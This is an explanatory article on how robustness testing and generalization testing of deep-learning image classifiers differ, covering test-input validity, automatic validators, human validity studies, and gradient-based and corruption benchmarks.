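# Generalization testing and robustness testing of deep learning systems, and the inputs each requires

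## What does each kind of testing ask of a trained network?

Robustness testing and generalization testing both check a deep learning system, which is a program built around a neural network that has learned its task from examples. Robustness testing checks that the network's answer stays correct when someone alters an input without changing its meaning, for instance by adding a little noise to a photograph. Generalization testing checks that the network answers correctly on valid inputs that are new to it and are not altered copies of known ones. Researchers often use the same networks and image collections for both, but the two kinds of testing need different test inputs, and testers get the right answers for those inputs from different sources.

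Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take in a picture as a grid of numbers and return one class from a fixed list. A long-standing example is recognizing handwritten digits. The MNIST collection of digits, published in 1998, holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a 28 by 28 grid of grey values with a label from 0 to 9. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs for the training images mostly match the labels. Developers often hold back some further images, called validation data, to choose settings such as the speed of training. They should not use the test images for either purpose, because those images stand in for data that does not exist yet.

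To classify a digit, the network turns 784 grey values into ten scores, called logits, through a fixed series of multiplications, additions and other operations, and returns the class with the highest score. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the picture shows a digit. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, note that in ordinary software a square-root function can check for a negative number and raise an error, whereas a classifier of animal pictures will return the name of an animal for a picture of a car. Similarly, a digit classifier assigns a digit to every one of the about 10<sup>1888</sup> possible images of MNIST's size with 256 grey levels, almost all of which look like static.

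So a tester cannot rely on the network to reject meaningless inputs, and also needs to know the right answer for each meaningful one. Software engineers call the source of right answers an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. This problem is unusually severe for learned systems. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, points out that people build these systems for questions nobody has answered beforehand, and that companies commonly pay labelling firms to supply answers by hand. A partial substitute for an oracle is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. For example, if brightening a photograph should never change its class, a tester can detect a violation of that rule without knowing what the photograph shows.

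### Correctness and robustness as formulas

Zhang and colleagues give definitions that separate the two goals fairly well. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of future data, $x$ an input drawn from it, $h(x)$ the network's answer and $c(x)$ the true label. Correctness is the probability that the last two agree:

$$E(h) = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[h(x) = c(x)]$$

Nobody can compute this number, since future data are not available. What developers compute is empirical correctness, the share of right answers on $m$ test inputs with known labels $y_i$:

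$$\hat{E}(h) = \frac{\left|\{\, i : h(x_i) = y_i \,\}\right|}{m}$$

where the top line counts the test inputs on which answer and label match. This is ordinary test accuracy. It estimates $E(h)$ only if the test inputs are a fair sample of $\mathcal{D}$, and a good deal hangs on that condition. The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, spell it out: test error is a good guide to a model's expected error on the assumption that new data follow the same distribution as the data collected so far. They call success under that assumption i.i.d. generalization, for "independent and identically distributed". A tester who wants to know about a different population of inputs has to go and get inputs from it.

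Robustness, for Zhang and colleagues, is a difference between two correctness values. If $S$ is the system and $\delta(S)$ the same system under perturbation, then

$$r = E(S) - E(\delta(S))$$

The perturbation may affect the data, the training program or the underlying software library. For a trained network, testers usually perturb the inputs. A large $r$ means that the perturbation turned many correct answers into wrong ones. A small $r$ means little without $E(S)$, because a network that answers "1" to every image has an $r$ of zero but is right only about a tenth of the time.

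A stricter definition concerns one input at a time. A network is locally robust at $x$ if its answer is the same for every input within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\forall x' : \lVert x - x' \rVert_p \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) = h(x')$$

The subscript $p$ selects the distance measure. With $p = 0$ the distance is the number of pixels that differ, with $p = 2$ it is the straight-line distance, and with $p = \infty$ it is the largest change to any single pixel. Two images can be close under one measure and far apart under another. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changing the value of all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives a distance of 2.8 for $p = 2$ but only 0.1 for $p = \infty$. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 under both measures.

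This formula no longer includes $c(x)$. Local robustness requires only that the network's answer stay constant, even if it is wrong. A network that labels a particular 3 as an 8, and does the same for every input within distance $\varepsilon$, is therefore locally robust there. The formula also assumes that the true label is constant within that distance. If the tester sets $\varepsilon$ high enough to turn a 3 into a real 8, a network that labels both correctly counts as not robust.

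Zhang and colleagues add a global version that covers every pair of nearby inputs and requires only that the difference in their outputs be small. Some such relaxation is unavoidable, because any image can be turned into any other in small steps. If all neighbouring images had to receive the same class, the network would have to assign that class to every image.

Pixel distance is only one way to limit the alterations. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) sets three conditions on the altered input in a search for a local failure: it must belong to a set of admissible inputs, lie close enough to the original by some chosen measure, and change the network's behaviour by at least a stated amount. The measure can be based on meaning. *SeFaR* (2026), a framework for testing with semantic changes, defines semantic-feature robustness as the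 condition $N(x) = N(\Delta(x, f))$ for every input $x$ and every feature $f$ in a given set, where $N$ is the network and $\Delta$ changes the input with respect to that feature.

*SeFaR* presents this alongside another condition, the functional requirement $\phi_x(x) \Rightarrow \phi_y(N(x))$, which requires the output to meet a stated postcondition whenever the input meets a stated precondition. For digits, the precondition might be "two closed loops, one above the other" and the postcondition "the answer is 8". The condition applies to any input that fits the description, including one nobody has collected yet, and doesn't involve comparing an original with an altered copy. This brings it close to generalization testing.

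### Altered inputs and new inputs

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes robustness testing from generalization testing by where the test inputs come from. DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepTest only change the pixels of existing images, so Weissl and colleagues consider them suitable for exposing weak robustness. Other tools produce functionally new inputs that depart from the training distribution, and these test whether the network generalizes to cases outside its training data. Weissl and colleagues remark that the literature often leaves this distinction unclear.

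Robustness tests alter a seed, which is an existing or sampled input. If the alteration preserves the seed's meaning, the altered input keeps the seed's label, so these tests are easy to produce in bulk. Generalization tests use new inputs that aren't derived from a labeled one, so a person or an automated method has to label them.

Reusing the seed's label, however, assumes that the perturbation does not change the correct answer. *TESTNAV* (2026) describes robustness testing as evaluation under controlled perturbations "intended to preserve task semantics", but Riccio and Tonella checked five test generators and found that the generated images did not always keep the label of their seed. When the label changes, the test may count a correct answer as an error.

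### One classifier, three scores

A hypothetical digit classifier scores 98% on its test set of 10,000 images, 93% on the same images with noise added, and 90% on 10,000 digits from new writers.

An ordinary test set may already contain new writers. MNIST's does, as Wagstaff (2025) explains in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*. The US standards institute NIST collected handwriting from Census Bureau field staff, and then from 500 high school students in Maryland to make a harder test from a different population. An early comparison of 46 classifiers from 26 organizations found the students' digits significantly more difficult. The makers of MNIST then mixed both groups into the training and test sets, but put no writer in both. Accuracy on MNIST, where the best result is 99.87%, therefore measures generalization to new people from groups already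 in the training data. In the invented example, the new writers belong to a group with no members in the training data.

The 98% estimates how often the network is correct on data like the test set. If the 10,000 images were independent draws, the estimate would fall within about 0.3 percentage points of the true value 95% of the time. In a set like MNIST, whose test images come from 535 writers, the images are not quite independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Developers who compare many models on the same test images may also end up choosing models that happen to suit those images. *Cold Case* (2019) reconstructed MNIST and recovered 50,000 lost test digits, which gave researchers a fresh sample for measuring how much less reliable a quarter-century of reuse had made the official set.

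A score of this kind also doesn't directly give the error rate for a new use of the same digits. Wagstaff trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, that misread 2.07% of single MNIST digits. If its errors were independent and equally likely for every digit, it would misread about 9.9% of five-digit ZIP codes. It misread 7.0% of realistic ZIP codes, in which one person had written all five digits. Wagstaff thinks the different mix of digits in ZIP codes, combined with unequal error rates across digits, probably contributes to the gap.

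The 93% accuracy gives a robustness loss of $r = 0.98 - 0.93 = 0.05$. The noise must have caused the drop, since the images are the same as before and only the noise differs. Errors rose from 200 to 700, so the network went from right to wrong on at least 500 images. The number could be as high as 700 if the noise corrected all of the original errors.

The 93% applies only to that type and strength of noise. Blur might lower the network's accuracy by one point or by thirty. The score also does not establish local robustness, which covers every alteration within the distance $\varepsilon$, because the test tried only one noisy version of each image. If that noise lies within $\varepsilon$, the network can be both correct and locally robust on at most 93% of the images. If the noise made some digits unreadable, part of the drop in accuracy is due to the test rather than the network.

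The network scores 90% on the new group, eight points lower than on the original test set. Because the new digits have no counterparts in the original set, the drop could have several causes. The new group may form its digits differently, or its writing may be harder for people to read too. The images may also have been prepared differently. Wagstaff notes that in the NIST collection, the method of cutting single digits out of the forms differed between the Census staff and the students, so the handwriting and the image processing changed together.

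The gap between 93% and 90% depends on how much noise the tester chose to add and how legibly the new writers write, so it doesn't show that the network copes better with noise than with new writers. Doubling the noise might push the 93% below 90%, and a more legible group of writers might raise the 90% to 97%. None of the three figures gives the accuracy on noisy digits from new writers either, and nothing in the data supports adding the two losses to estimate it at 85%.

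### Four kinds of test input

An input can fail to test what the tester intended, so it helps to sort inputs by what happened to their labels. Riccio and Tonella call an input "valid" if someone who knows the domain can confidently assign it a label from that domain.

| Kind of input | Digit example | Right answer | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, label kept | A 3 with light noise | 3, from the seed | Robustness testing |
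| Altered, label changed | A 3 with its gaps closed to form an 8 | 8, which someone must supply | Misleading under the old label; a test of generalization under the new one |
| New and valid | A 3 by an unfamiliar writer | 3, which someone must supply | Generalization testing |
| Invalid | Static, or a picture of a shoe | None in the domain | Neither goal |

Altered inputs whose correct label has changed cause the most trouble, because they look like robustness tests. If testers score them against the seed's label, correct answers count as failures and a network gets credit for missing a real change.

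In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) distinguish the two kinds of alteration by whether the altered feature is relevant to the task. A feature is relevant if at least one pair of inputs that differ only in that feature have different true labels, and irrelevant otherwise. For a network that detects glasses in portraits, the glasses are relevant and the eyebrows are not. They use changes to relevant features to test generalization. If changing an irrelevant feature shifts the network's score for a class by more than a set threshold, they call the feature spurious and count this as a robustness failure.

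The 2026 paper draws the boundary differently from Weissl and colleagues, although the two papers share three authors. For Weissl and colleagues, the origin of an input determines which goal it serves. In the 2026 paper, every test input descends from a generated seed, and the goal depends on which feature changed. The newer criterion explains more about a failure because it identifies the feature responsible, but it does not label individual images. One pair with differing labels is enough to make a feature relevant, even though many other changes to that feature leave the label the same. Closing the gaps in a 3 halfway, for example, may still leave a 3, so each altered image has to be checked separately.

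### Disagreement over the word "robustness"

Many authors use "robustness" far more broadly than this. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, call it an "overloaded term". The meanings they found include accuracy on held-out test data, steady performance on modified inputs, generalization within or across domains, and resistance to deliberate attack. Each of the three scores in the digit example measures robustness in at least one of these senses.

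Under a narrower proposal, a corrupted image is a rare sample from an unchanged distribution, while a distribution shift is a change in the distribution itself. For a network that reads street signs in one country, a sign in a freak snowstorm is a rare case, and handling it is a matter of robustness. Moving the cameras to a country with different signs and another language is a distribution shift.

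Other researchers use "robustness" for such shifts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines "effective robustness" as accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict, based on the trend among standard models. By that definition, the digit classifier's 90% has to be compared with other classifiers' results. If others with 98% on the test set typically managed 85% on the new writers, 90% would be impressive. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that current methods mostly measure robustness through standard generalization and task accuracy, without a theoretical justification.

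Freiesleben and Grote defend a broad use of "robustness" on principle. They define it as a target staying stable, within a stated tolerance, under a stated range of changes to something else. If the target is accuracy in use and the population of inputs changes, the fall from 98% to 90% is a failure of robustness for anyone whose tolerance is below eight points. They prefer this term to "out-of-distribution generalization" because they argue that the latter leaves open which distribution the model should generalize to and how large a drop is acceptable. That is a fair complaint about loose uses of "generalization", but a tester can address it by naming the population and the acceptable drop. The broad definition also groups noisy copies with unfamiliar handwriting, although testing them requires different inputs and different oracles.

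Official documents mostly don't distinguish clearly between generalization and robustness. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, gives a single definition for "robustness or generalizability". In a technical report on neural networks, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2021) define robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances" and mention a change of domain as an example.

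The IEEE glossary of software engineering, which Zhang and colleagues quote, gives an older and broader definition of robustness as the degree to which a system functions correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". A square-root function, for example, should report an error when given a negative number. But a plain digit classifier has no way to report an error, and a picture of a shoe has no correct digit. The formula for $r$ doesn't cover this case, because it counts agreements with a true label. Testing for robustness in the IEEE sense would require a different pass criterion, such as whether the system flags the input or declines to answer.

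The ambiguity has legal consequences in Europe. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires an appropriate level of robustness from high-risk systems but sets no metric or threshold, as Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) complain in *Lost in Vagueness*. ISO/IEC 25059, the standard they consult for possible threats, lists unseen and invalid data alongside adversarial data. They propose that anyone claiming robustness specify what has to stay stable and against which changes. For the digit classifier, accuracy has to stay stable. The change could be a level of noise or a new group of writers, and a manufacturer who had tested only one of them would have no evidence about the other.

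## When is a test input valid, and who supplies its label?

A generated picture of a house number can be readable even if it doesn't look like a photograph, and a realistic one can show a different digit from its seed. Testers therefore have to distinguish validity, realism, closeness to the training data, and label preservation.

A test input is valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently label it. It is realistic if it could pass for something from the real world. Riccio and Tonella mention a digitally altered picture of a dog that looks extremely unrealistic but that people may still recognize as an animal. Closeness to the training data is statistical and depends on the network, because one network's training images may include a style of lettering that another's lack. A label-preserving input has the same correct answer as its seed.

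| Image | Valid | Realistic | Close to the training data | Keeps its seed's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House-number photo of a 5, slightly darkened | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convincing house-number photo of a 1, derived from a 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Black-and-white outline of a 5, derived from a photo of a 5 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| New photo of a 5 in unfamiliar lettering | Yes | Yes | No | Has no seed |
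| Patchwork of familiar textures that shows no object | No | No | By some measures | No |

A robustness test reuses the label of the seed, the input it was made from, so the modified input must still fit that label. Any input that does is also valid, since an image that still shows a 5 is an image of a digit. However, a valid input can no longer fit its seed's label if, for example, the 5 has become a 6. A generalization test needs a valid input and a new label for it.

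Inputs for generalization and robustness tests do not strictly have to be realistic, though realism affects how much a failure matters. Riccio and Tonella consider pixel-level changes more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, because working cameras seldom produce them. The inputs do not have to be close to the training data either, and inputs that are too close defeat the purpose of a generalization test. Most automatic validators still measure closeness, because a program can compute it without identifying what the picture shows.

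### How an automatic validator works

The common design uses a variational autoencoder, or VAE, which consists of two networks that developers train together. The encoder compresses an image $x$ into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers $z$, the latent space. The decoder takes a sample of those numbers and tries to redraw the image. If $\hat{x}$ is the redrawn image, training minimizes

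$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\Vert\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, here in its simplest form. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution $q(z \mid x)$ is from a standard normal distribution, which keeps the latent space smooth. Because $z$ is much smaller than the image, the VAE can't copy pixels and has to rely on regularities in its training images. A VAE trained on digits therefore reconstructs a new 5 well but a shoe badly. The validator computes the reconstruction error for each test image and marks it invalid if the error exceeds a threshold.

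DAIV and SelfOracle, the two best-known validators of this kind, both train their VAE on the same images as the network under test, but they set the threshold differently. DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation) comes from Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. Its decoder returns a mean and a spread for each pixel, and the score is the probability of the original image under those values. To place the threshold, DAIV needs a second collection of images that certainly don't belong: they must have the same size as the valid ones and show different categories. For MNIST, Dola and colleagues used pictures of clothing. They tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure,

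$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of rejected images that really are foreign and $R$ is the share of foreign images that the validator rejects. The best threshold reached 0.99 for MNIST. For the Street View House Numbers collection (SVHN), which holds small colour photographs of digits from number plates, it reached 0.94.

SelfOracle, originally a monitor for self-driving cars, needs no foreign images. It fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors $e$ of the training images. The tester then chooses a tolerable rate of false alarms $\alpha$, and the threshold $\theta$ follows from the fitted curve $g$:

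$$\int_{\theta}^{\infty} g(e)\,de = \alpha$$

Riccio and Tonella set $\alpha$ to 0.01%, which means rejecting about one ordinary image in 10,000. This rule limits how many ordinary images the tester loses, but not how many invalid ones get through. DAIV's rule accounts for both errors, though only for the foreign collection that the tester picked. Telling digits from trousers is also much easier than telling a damaged but readable 5 from an unreadable one, so an F-measure of 0.99 on the easier task is weak evidence of how well the rule classifies generated images near the border of readability.

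Dola and colleagues also note that a generative model sometimes assigns a higher probability to images unlike its training data than to images like it. A VAE trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, can do this with images of house numbers. They chose MNIST and SVHN for their experiments because models trained on those datasets don't have this problem. When they ran DAIV on the output of three test generators, it marked 42% of the images invalid on average, including every image from one of the generators. These results relied on the VAE, and the researchers didn't ask people whether they could read the digits.

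### What people made of 1,080 reported failures

According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), researchers who build test generators often print sample images to show that they look natural, or report the share that someone judged valid by hand. Riccio and Tonella instead had people judge the outputs of several tools in the same way. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal numbers of an image-generating model, and DeepJanus changes the curves of a vector drawing. They tested the tools on MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.4 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

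Each tool produced 100 images for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet. The researchers did not use DeepJanus on ImageNet because they found no good way to represent complex photographs as drawings. The intended label was always "5" for the digit tasks and "pizza" for ImageNet, and the network gave every image a different label. The tools had therefore reported 1,080 failures, and the researchers wanted to find out how many were real.

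The judges were 220 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, all with approval ratings above 95%. For each image, two workers either named its class or said that it didn't belong to the domain. Each survey included one very easy image to catch inattentive workers. Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the two workers disagreed about validity, which left 914. The table gives the percentage of these 914 images that the workers judged valid and, of the valid ones, the percentage that kept the seed's label.

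| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 | 92 | 77 | 79 | 90 | 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 | 60 | 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 | 93 | 61 | 9 | – | – |

The two automatic validators accepted an average of 84% of the images across the three tasks (about 78% for MNIST, 75% for SVHN and 100% for ImageNet). This average weights the tasks equally, although ImageNet contributed only 80 images. Label preservation was much worse on SVHN's house numbers, where on average only 38% of the valid images still showed a 5. For the other 62%, the tool had compared the network's answer with the wrong label.

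Sinvad's house numbers are the clearest case. The two judges agreed about the validity of 74 of its 100 images and accepted 67 of them, which gives the 90% in the table. Only about six of the 67 were still fives. People read one of the others as a 1, for example. If the network also answered "1", the tool recorded a failure even though the network was right. Sinvad searches for changes that make the network stop answering "5", and turning the 5 into a 1 is an effective way to do that. Riccio and Tonella think the tool changes the digit so often because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it doesn't keep the generating model's internal values within the range seen in training.

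About 94 of the 100 images were therefore useless as robustness tests. The 67 valid images are still suitable for generalization testing because they are new, people can read them, and the judges have already labeled them. The tester would have to score the network again against those labels, and many of the reported failures might disappear.

The judges may have misread some of the house numbers that were counted as losing their label. SVHN images are only 32 pixels wide and sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits, and the two judges disagreed about the validity of roughly a quarter of them. DLFuzz adds only slight noise, which shouldn't turn one digit into another, yet half of its valid house numbers lost their label. Asking the same judges to label the unaltered seeds would show how much of the label loss comes from misreading.

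### Why failures contain so many changed labels

All the images in this study were failures, so its percentages apply only to failures. Suppose a tool alters 1,000 images, and ten of them (1%) no longer match their original labels. The network classifies those ten correctly and misclassifies 30 of the other 990. Because the tool checks against the original labels, it reports 40 failures, and a quarter of them are false. A generator that almost always preserves labels can still produce a misleading list of failures, and the false share grows as the network becomes more accurate.

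This is why the high score of *DILLEMA* (2025) isn't directly comparable. The tool edits images with a language model and a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Human assessors correctly classified 99.7% of a sample of 300 images, but that sample came from everything the tool had generated. The study also included a more informative test, using a separate sample of 100 images that the network had misclassified, and people could still classify most of those correctly.

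Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, looked only at failures, using 364 human assessors and three types of image generator. With the larger of two search steps, the diffusion model produced 73 failures on photographs of pizza. Assessors judged all of them valid, and 63 kept their label. On house numbers the same method produced 95 failures, of which 22 were valid and four kept their label. A more powerful image generator evidently doesn't solve the problem for every kind of picture. These rates aren't quite comparable with the earlier ones, because Maryam and colleagues counted an image as valid only if both assessors accepted it and kept disputed images in the total. By that rule Sinvad's 90% on house numbers would be 67%.

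The seeds are another weak point in their experiment. For two of the three generators, the seed was itself a generated image, labeled with the class the researchers had requested. They kept a seed only if the network under test predicted that class. This discards seeds that the network misclassifies, which may be interesting failures in their own right. It also keeps any seed that doesn't show the requested class if the network wrongly predicts that class.

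### Where validators and people part ways

Riccio and Tonella report that the automatic validators agreed with human judgement 78% of the time, which they call a good match. But people judged most of the images valid, so a program that accepted every image would have agreed with them about 88% of the time, averaged in the same way.

The validators also missed most of the 95 images, out of 914, that people judged invalid. DAIV rejected 40 of them and SelfOracle 29. Thirty of DAIV's 40 and all 29 of SelfOracle's were house numbers generated by DeepJanus, a set in which the validators rejected nearly every image, readable or not. DAIV rejected 216 images that people considered valid, and SelfOracle rejected 107.

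The wrong rejections come from the image background. Every MNIST digit sits on a black background, and the pixel-changing tools often leave a faint grey one that people hardly notice. A VAE trained only on black backgrounds redraws the grey as black, and each background pixel adds a little to the reconstruction error. If 600 pixels are off by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the squared errors add up to 6, as much as if six pixels had flipped from black to white. Turning a 3 into a neat 8 adds almost nothing to the error, because the VAE was trained on thousands of eights. A validator of this type therefore can't detect a changed label, whatever threshold the tester sets.

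The same effect occurred with the house-number images that DeepJanus generated. These were black-and-white outlines, unlike the colour photographs in the training data. People agreed on 76 of the images and judged 46 of those valid. DAIV accepted none, and SelfOracle accepted only one, which people had rejected.

On ImageNet the validators made the opposite error and accepted every image. ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it learns enough edges, textures and patches of colour to reconstruct almost any image. Some of the images Sinvad generated were incoherent mixtures of these elements, but their reconstruction error stayed low because the elements were familiar. DAIV's foreign collection didn't help, because the VAE also reconstructed many of its celebrity faces well, and no threshold cleanly separated that collection from ImageNet.

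Given these results, the 42% that Dola and colleagues reported probably overstates how many of the generated images people would find unreadable. It is the share of generated images that a VAE scored as unlike its training data. In Riccio and Tonella's study, DAIV accepted only 37% of DLFuzz's MNIST images, while people accepted every one on which they agreed.

### Valid images outside the training distribution

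Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DistXplore*, object in principle to treating unfamiliar images as invalid. They define valid inputs as everything relevant to the task, such as all images of the digits 0 to 9. Training data are a small sample from that set and may not represent it well, so both valid and invalid inputs can lie inside or outside the training distribution. Their examples include digits "written in very different ways" and generated images that a VAE rejects although the digit is clearly visible.

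The human judgements support them, since people could read most of DeepJanus's outlines and all of DLFuzz's MNIST digits on which they agreed. Dola and colleagues, however, say a network should generalize to the distribution its training examples represent. A developer who promises only to read colour photographs of number plates can reasonably decline to be judged on outlines. But that is a decision about the product's scope, and a VAE has no information about it. It learns whatever the training images have in common, including accidents such as a black background. If testers discard every input that differs from those images, they can no longer discover that the training data were unrepresentative, which is a large part of what generalization testing is for.

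A deployed system could filter out unfamiliar inputs before they reach the network, in which case failures on them might hardly matter. Wang and colleagues tested this with a detector that flags suspicious inputs. For one MNIST network, it caught 68% of the errors DistXplore produced and all of those from a VAE-based generator designed to stay within the training distribution, so closeness to the training data didn't make errors harder to filter.

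Wang and colleagues' method of keeping test images valid is less convincing than their argument. They concede that validity is hard to define precisely and use a distance limit instead: an altered image $x'$ counts as valid if $\lVert x' - x \rVert_p < d$ for a valid seed $x$ and a "safe radius" $d$. In practice, they limit both the number of changed pixels and the size of the largest change. This keeps every test near an existing image, so the tests can't include the unfamiliar handwriting that motivates the argument. It also doesn't guarantee that the original label still applies. DistXplore shifts, rotates and brightens a group of images from one class until the network's scores for them resemble its scores for another class, and these changes risk making the original label wrong. Wang and colleagues chose conservative limits and had people check the errors, which is a sensible precaution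 with any distance rule.

### Validators that learn from people, and models that supply labels

Other ways of measuring closeness help somewhat. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared four automatic validators and found accuracies between 49% and 77%. Validators that measure an image's distance from the training data generally did better than those that rely on reconstruction. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, combine several measures of image similarity with active learning, in which a person judges images the program selects and the program learns from those judgments. Active learning improved average accuracy by 7.5%, bringing the total improvement over the methods they compared it with to at least 12.9%.

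Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *DeepNaqqal*, trained a validator directly on human judgements. They took the images and judgements from Riccio and Tonella's study, added 400 ImageNet images with new judgements, and retrained the last layers of an existing image classifier to label images "valid" or "invalid". On images held back from training, DeepNaqqal's labels matched human judgements for 98.0% of MNIST images, 85.9% of house-number images and 96.1% of ImageNet images. SelfOracle's matched for 83.4%, 75.9% and 93.9%, respectively.

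The comparison included three general-purpose models that accept images and text. Each received a written definition of validity and one image at a time. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, scored 78.2%, 75.2% and 92.2% on the three tasks, beating its predecessor GPT-4o on each, though newer models have since overtaken it. Adding labelled examples to the instructions made the models worse, because they repeated the examples' labels regardless of the image. On Sinvad's ImageNet pictures, which include the incoherent jumbles, GPT-5.1 agreed with people 68.3% of the time, compared with 77.8% for DAIV and 86.3% for DeepNaqqal.

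A validator that accepted every image would score 96% on MNIST and 81% on the house numbers, because those were the proportions that people originally judged valid, and the held-back images preserve them. DeepNaqqal is the only one of the seven validators that beats both figures, and it beats the MNIST figure by two points. All its training images had "5" or "pizza" as their intended label, so its accuracy on other digits and objects is unknown. It also answers only "valid" or "invalid", so it would be right to accept Sinvad's fives that had become ones, but the tester would still need someone to label them as ones.

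Chen and colleagues use a vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, to label test images. Their tool, Detect, changes one feature of a generated image at a time. The model receives the original, the altered version and a mask that highlights the difference, and judges whether the change affects the attribute that matters for the task, such as the presence of glasses. Detect takes a majority vote over several images with the same change. If the feature is relevant, the model gives each altered image a new label. If it is irrelevant, the altered image keeps the original image's label.

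To check this procedure, Chen and colleagues put 1,069 questions to 69 people and compared seven models with their answers. On relabelling, six of the seven models came close to the level at which people agree with one another. Judging relevance was harder. For the remaining experiments, Chen and colleagues chose Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, a fairly small model that offered the best balance of accuracy, cost and speed.

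This makes new labels much cheaper, which removes one of the main practical obstacles to generalization testing. The method for irrelevant features is riskier, because a majority vote about a feature decides the label of every image in which that feature changed, including any image where the change covered the glasses. A labelling model may also make the same mistakes as the network under test, in which case both give the same wrong answer and the test passes. Glasses are also easy to recognize, whereas telling similar dog breeds apart takes expert knowledge. Chen and colleagues didn't trust general-purpose models to have that knowledge, so they skipped the relevance step for dog breeds.

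## How are inputs made for robustness testing?

A tester can reuse a seed's label only if altering the seed doesn't change the correct answer. Some testers allow any change below a size limit and search for the most damaging one. Others apply everyday defects, such as blur or fog, at fixed strengths. Still others check only that the model's answers before and after a change are related in a known way.

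### The worst change within a distance

In a worst-case test, the tester fixes a distance $\varepsilon$ and looks within it for the altered image that the network handles worst. "Worst" refers to the loss $J$, the number that training minimizes, which is high when the network gives the true class a low score. For a seed $x$ with label $y$, the target of the search is

$$\max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon} J(x', y)$$

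Nobody can try every image within the distance, so testers follow the gradient $\nabla_x J$, which shows for each pixel how fast the loss rises or falls as that pixel changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, all at once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and moves the image back inside the limit whenever it leaves.

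Such a search raises the loss far more than random noise of the same size does. Suppose the loss has a gradient of size 0.05 with respect to each of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit. Changing every pixel value by 0.1 in the direction that increases the loss raises it by about 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.9. If each value changes by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the loss typically changes by only about 0.14.

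The label stays correct as long as $\varepsilon$ is too small for any allowed change to alter what the picture shows. Testers usually choose values of $\varepsilon$ at which people barely notice a difference, so nobody has to inspect the images one by one.

A network can pass a robustness test and still fail on altered images that the test did not try. *RobOT* (Wang, Chen et al., 2021) defines a network's empirical robustness as its accuracy on the altered images that a named attack produces from a validation set. The score depends on the attack, so the same network could score 80% under FGSM and 50% under PGD. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) notes that new defences have often failed quickly against newer attacks. Formal verification can prove that no failing image exists within $\varepsilon$ of a seed, but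 it takes a lot of computation and works only for some kinds of network.

### Graded corruptions

Cameras produce bad images without any attacker, and for these the average case matters more than the worst. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\Pr_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}(h(t(x)) = y)\big]$$

where $t$ is a corruption drawn from a collection $T$, ideally as often as it occurs in the real world. Their benchmark ImageNet-C approximates this with 15 corruptions, including several kinds of noise and blur, snow, frost, fog and JPEG compression. Each comes in five severities. Applied to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the 75 combinations give 3.75 million test images. The program varies the details where it can, so that every picture gets its own fog. Networks under test should not have trained on these corruptions.

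Fog is harder than a change in brightness, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If $E_{s,t}$ is the error rate on corruption $t$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_t = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,t}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

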